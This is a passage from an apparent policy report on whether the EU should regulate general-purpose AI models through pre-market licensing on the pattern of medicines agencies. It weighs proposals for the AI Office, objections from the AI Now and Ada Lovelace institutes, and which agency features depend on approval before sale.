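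It also called for substantial funding for the regulator, some of it from large developers. It said an EU agency for AI should have resources well above those of Britain's aviation authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. The aviation authority has about seven times as many staff as the AI Office.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, wanted fewer of the bodies that the Act had created. They saw little reason to keep the scientific panel separate from the Advisory Forum, because the division of work between the two seemed unclear. They also wanted clearer criteria for choosing the outside experts who evaluate models for the AI Office. Their example was Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets precise standards of evidence for medical treatments and commissions independent reviews.

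The second suggestion fits the agencies' experience better than the first. Companies have seats on the Forum, so a merged body would mix their representatives with the independent scientists. After *D&A Pharma*, the Commission would have trouble defending that body's advice in court.

More recent campaigners have focused on getting companies' claims checked. Uuk reported that the open letter of November 2026 asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Computing use matters because a company's own figure can determine whether its model is classed as a systemic risk. The EU could build this capacity by enlarging the AI Office, paying outside evaluators or creating an agency. None of these options would require a licence for each model.

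### The case against licences

The AI Now Institute (2024) sees real advantages in the FDA's approach but doubts that it would work for general-purpose models. The institute thinks the approach suits finished applications best, because regulators can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. It expects that regulating the underlying model this way would raise problems that may be intractable. The CHMP asks whether a drug works against a named disease at a stated dose, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so it is much harder to say what its maker would have to prove.

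The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that the FDA's methods cover a narrow range of risks and that nobody understands well how these models lead to harm. It drew the opposite conclusion because a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, where the companies downstream may be unable to contain it. Which side is right depends on the harm. A health regulator can test a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But if a model can find new ways into power-station computers, checking individual applications won't remove that ability, so someone has to examine the model itself.

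Cost is another objection. Clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that expensive approvals tend to protect large companies from new competitors. It suggested lighter rules for small developers. The objection is weaker for the few companies that can already afford to train a frontier model, but it would become stronger if legislators set the threshold for requiring approval too low or didn't raise it as computing became cheaper.

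A licence to sell would also not have covered the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during testing. Medicines law requires permission for trials on people as well as for sale. The EU could require permission for risky AI tests, but that rule would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in California.

Perhaps the most practical problem is that today's tests would often not give an agency good grounds to either approve or refuse a model. The agency might block useful models out of caution, or approve dangerous ones and officially assure the public of their safety without enough evidence. Supporters of licences can fairly answer that companies already decide whether to release models on the same poor evidence, and have more to gain from a release than an agency would.

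### Which features depend on approval before sale?

| Feature of the agencies | Does it need approval before sale? |
| --- | --- |
| The company must prove that its product is safe before selling it | Yes |
| Rolling review | Mostly, because companies share early data to get approval sooner |
| Fees for each application, as at EMA | Yes, though legislators could charge large developers a yearly fee instead |
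| Rejecting an application that leaves out notified studies, as at EFSA | Yes, though a fine could punish the same omission |
| Monitoring after release, as by the PRAC | No, if regulators can order changes to a product already on sale |
| A standing emergency task force | No |
| A duty to explain departures from an opinion | No, since the Commission already has one when it restricts chemicals on sale |
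| Pay for experts, conflict-of-interest rules and published dissent | No |

Most of the features that depend on product approval are ways to get information from companies. They work because a company that withholds information may have to wait longer to sell its product. Fines and withdrawal under the AI Act are a weaker substitute when the evidence is uncertain, because the Commission has to build its own case, largely from the company's documents, and then defend it in court.
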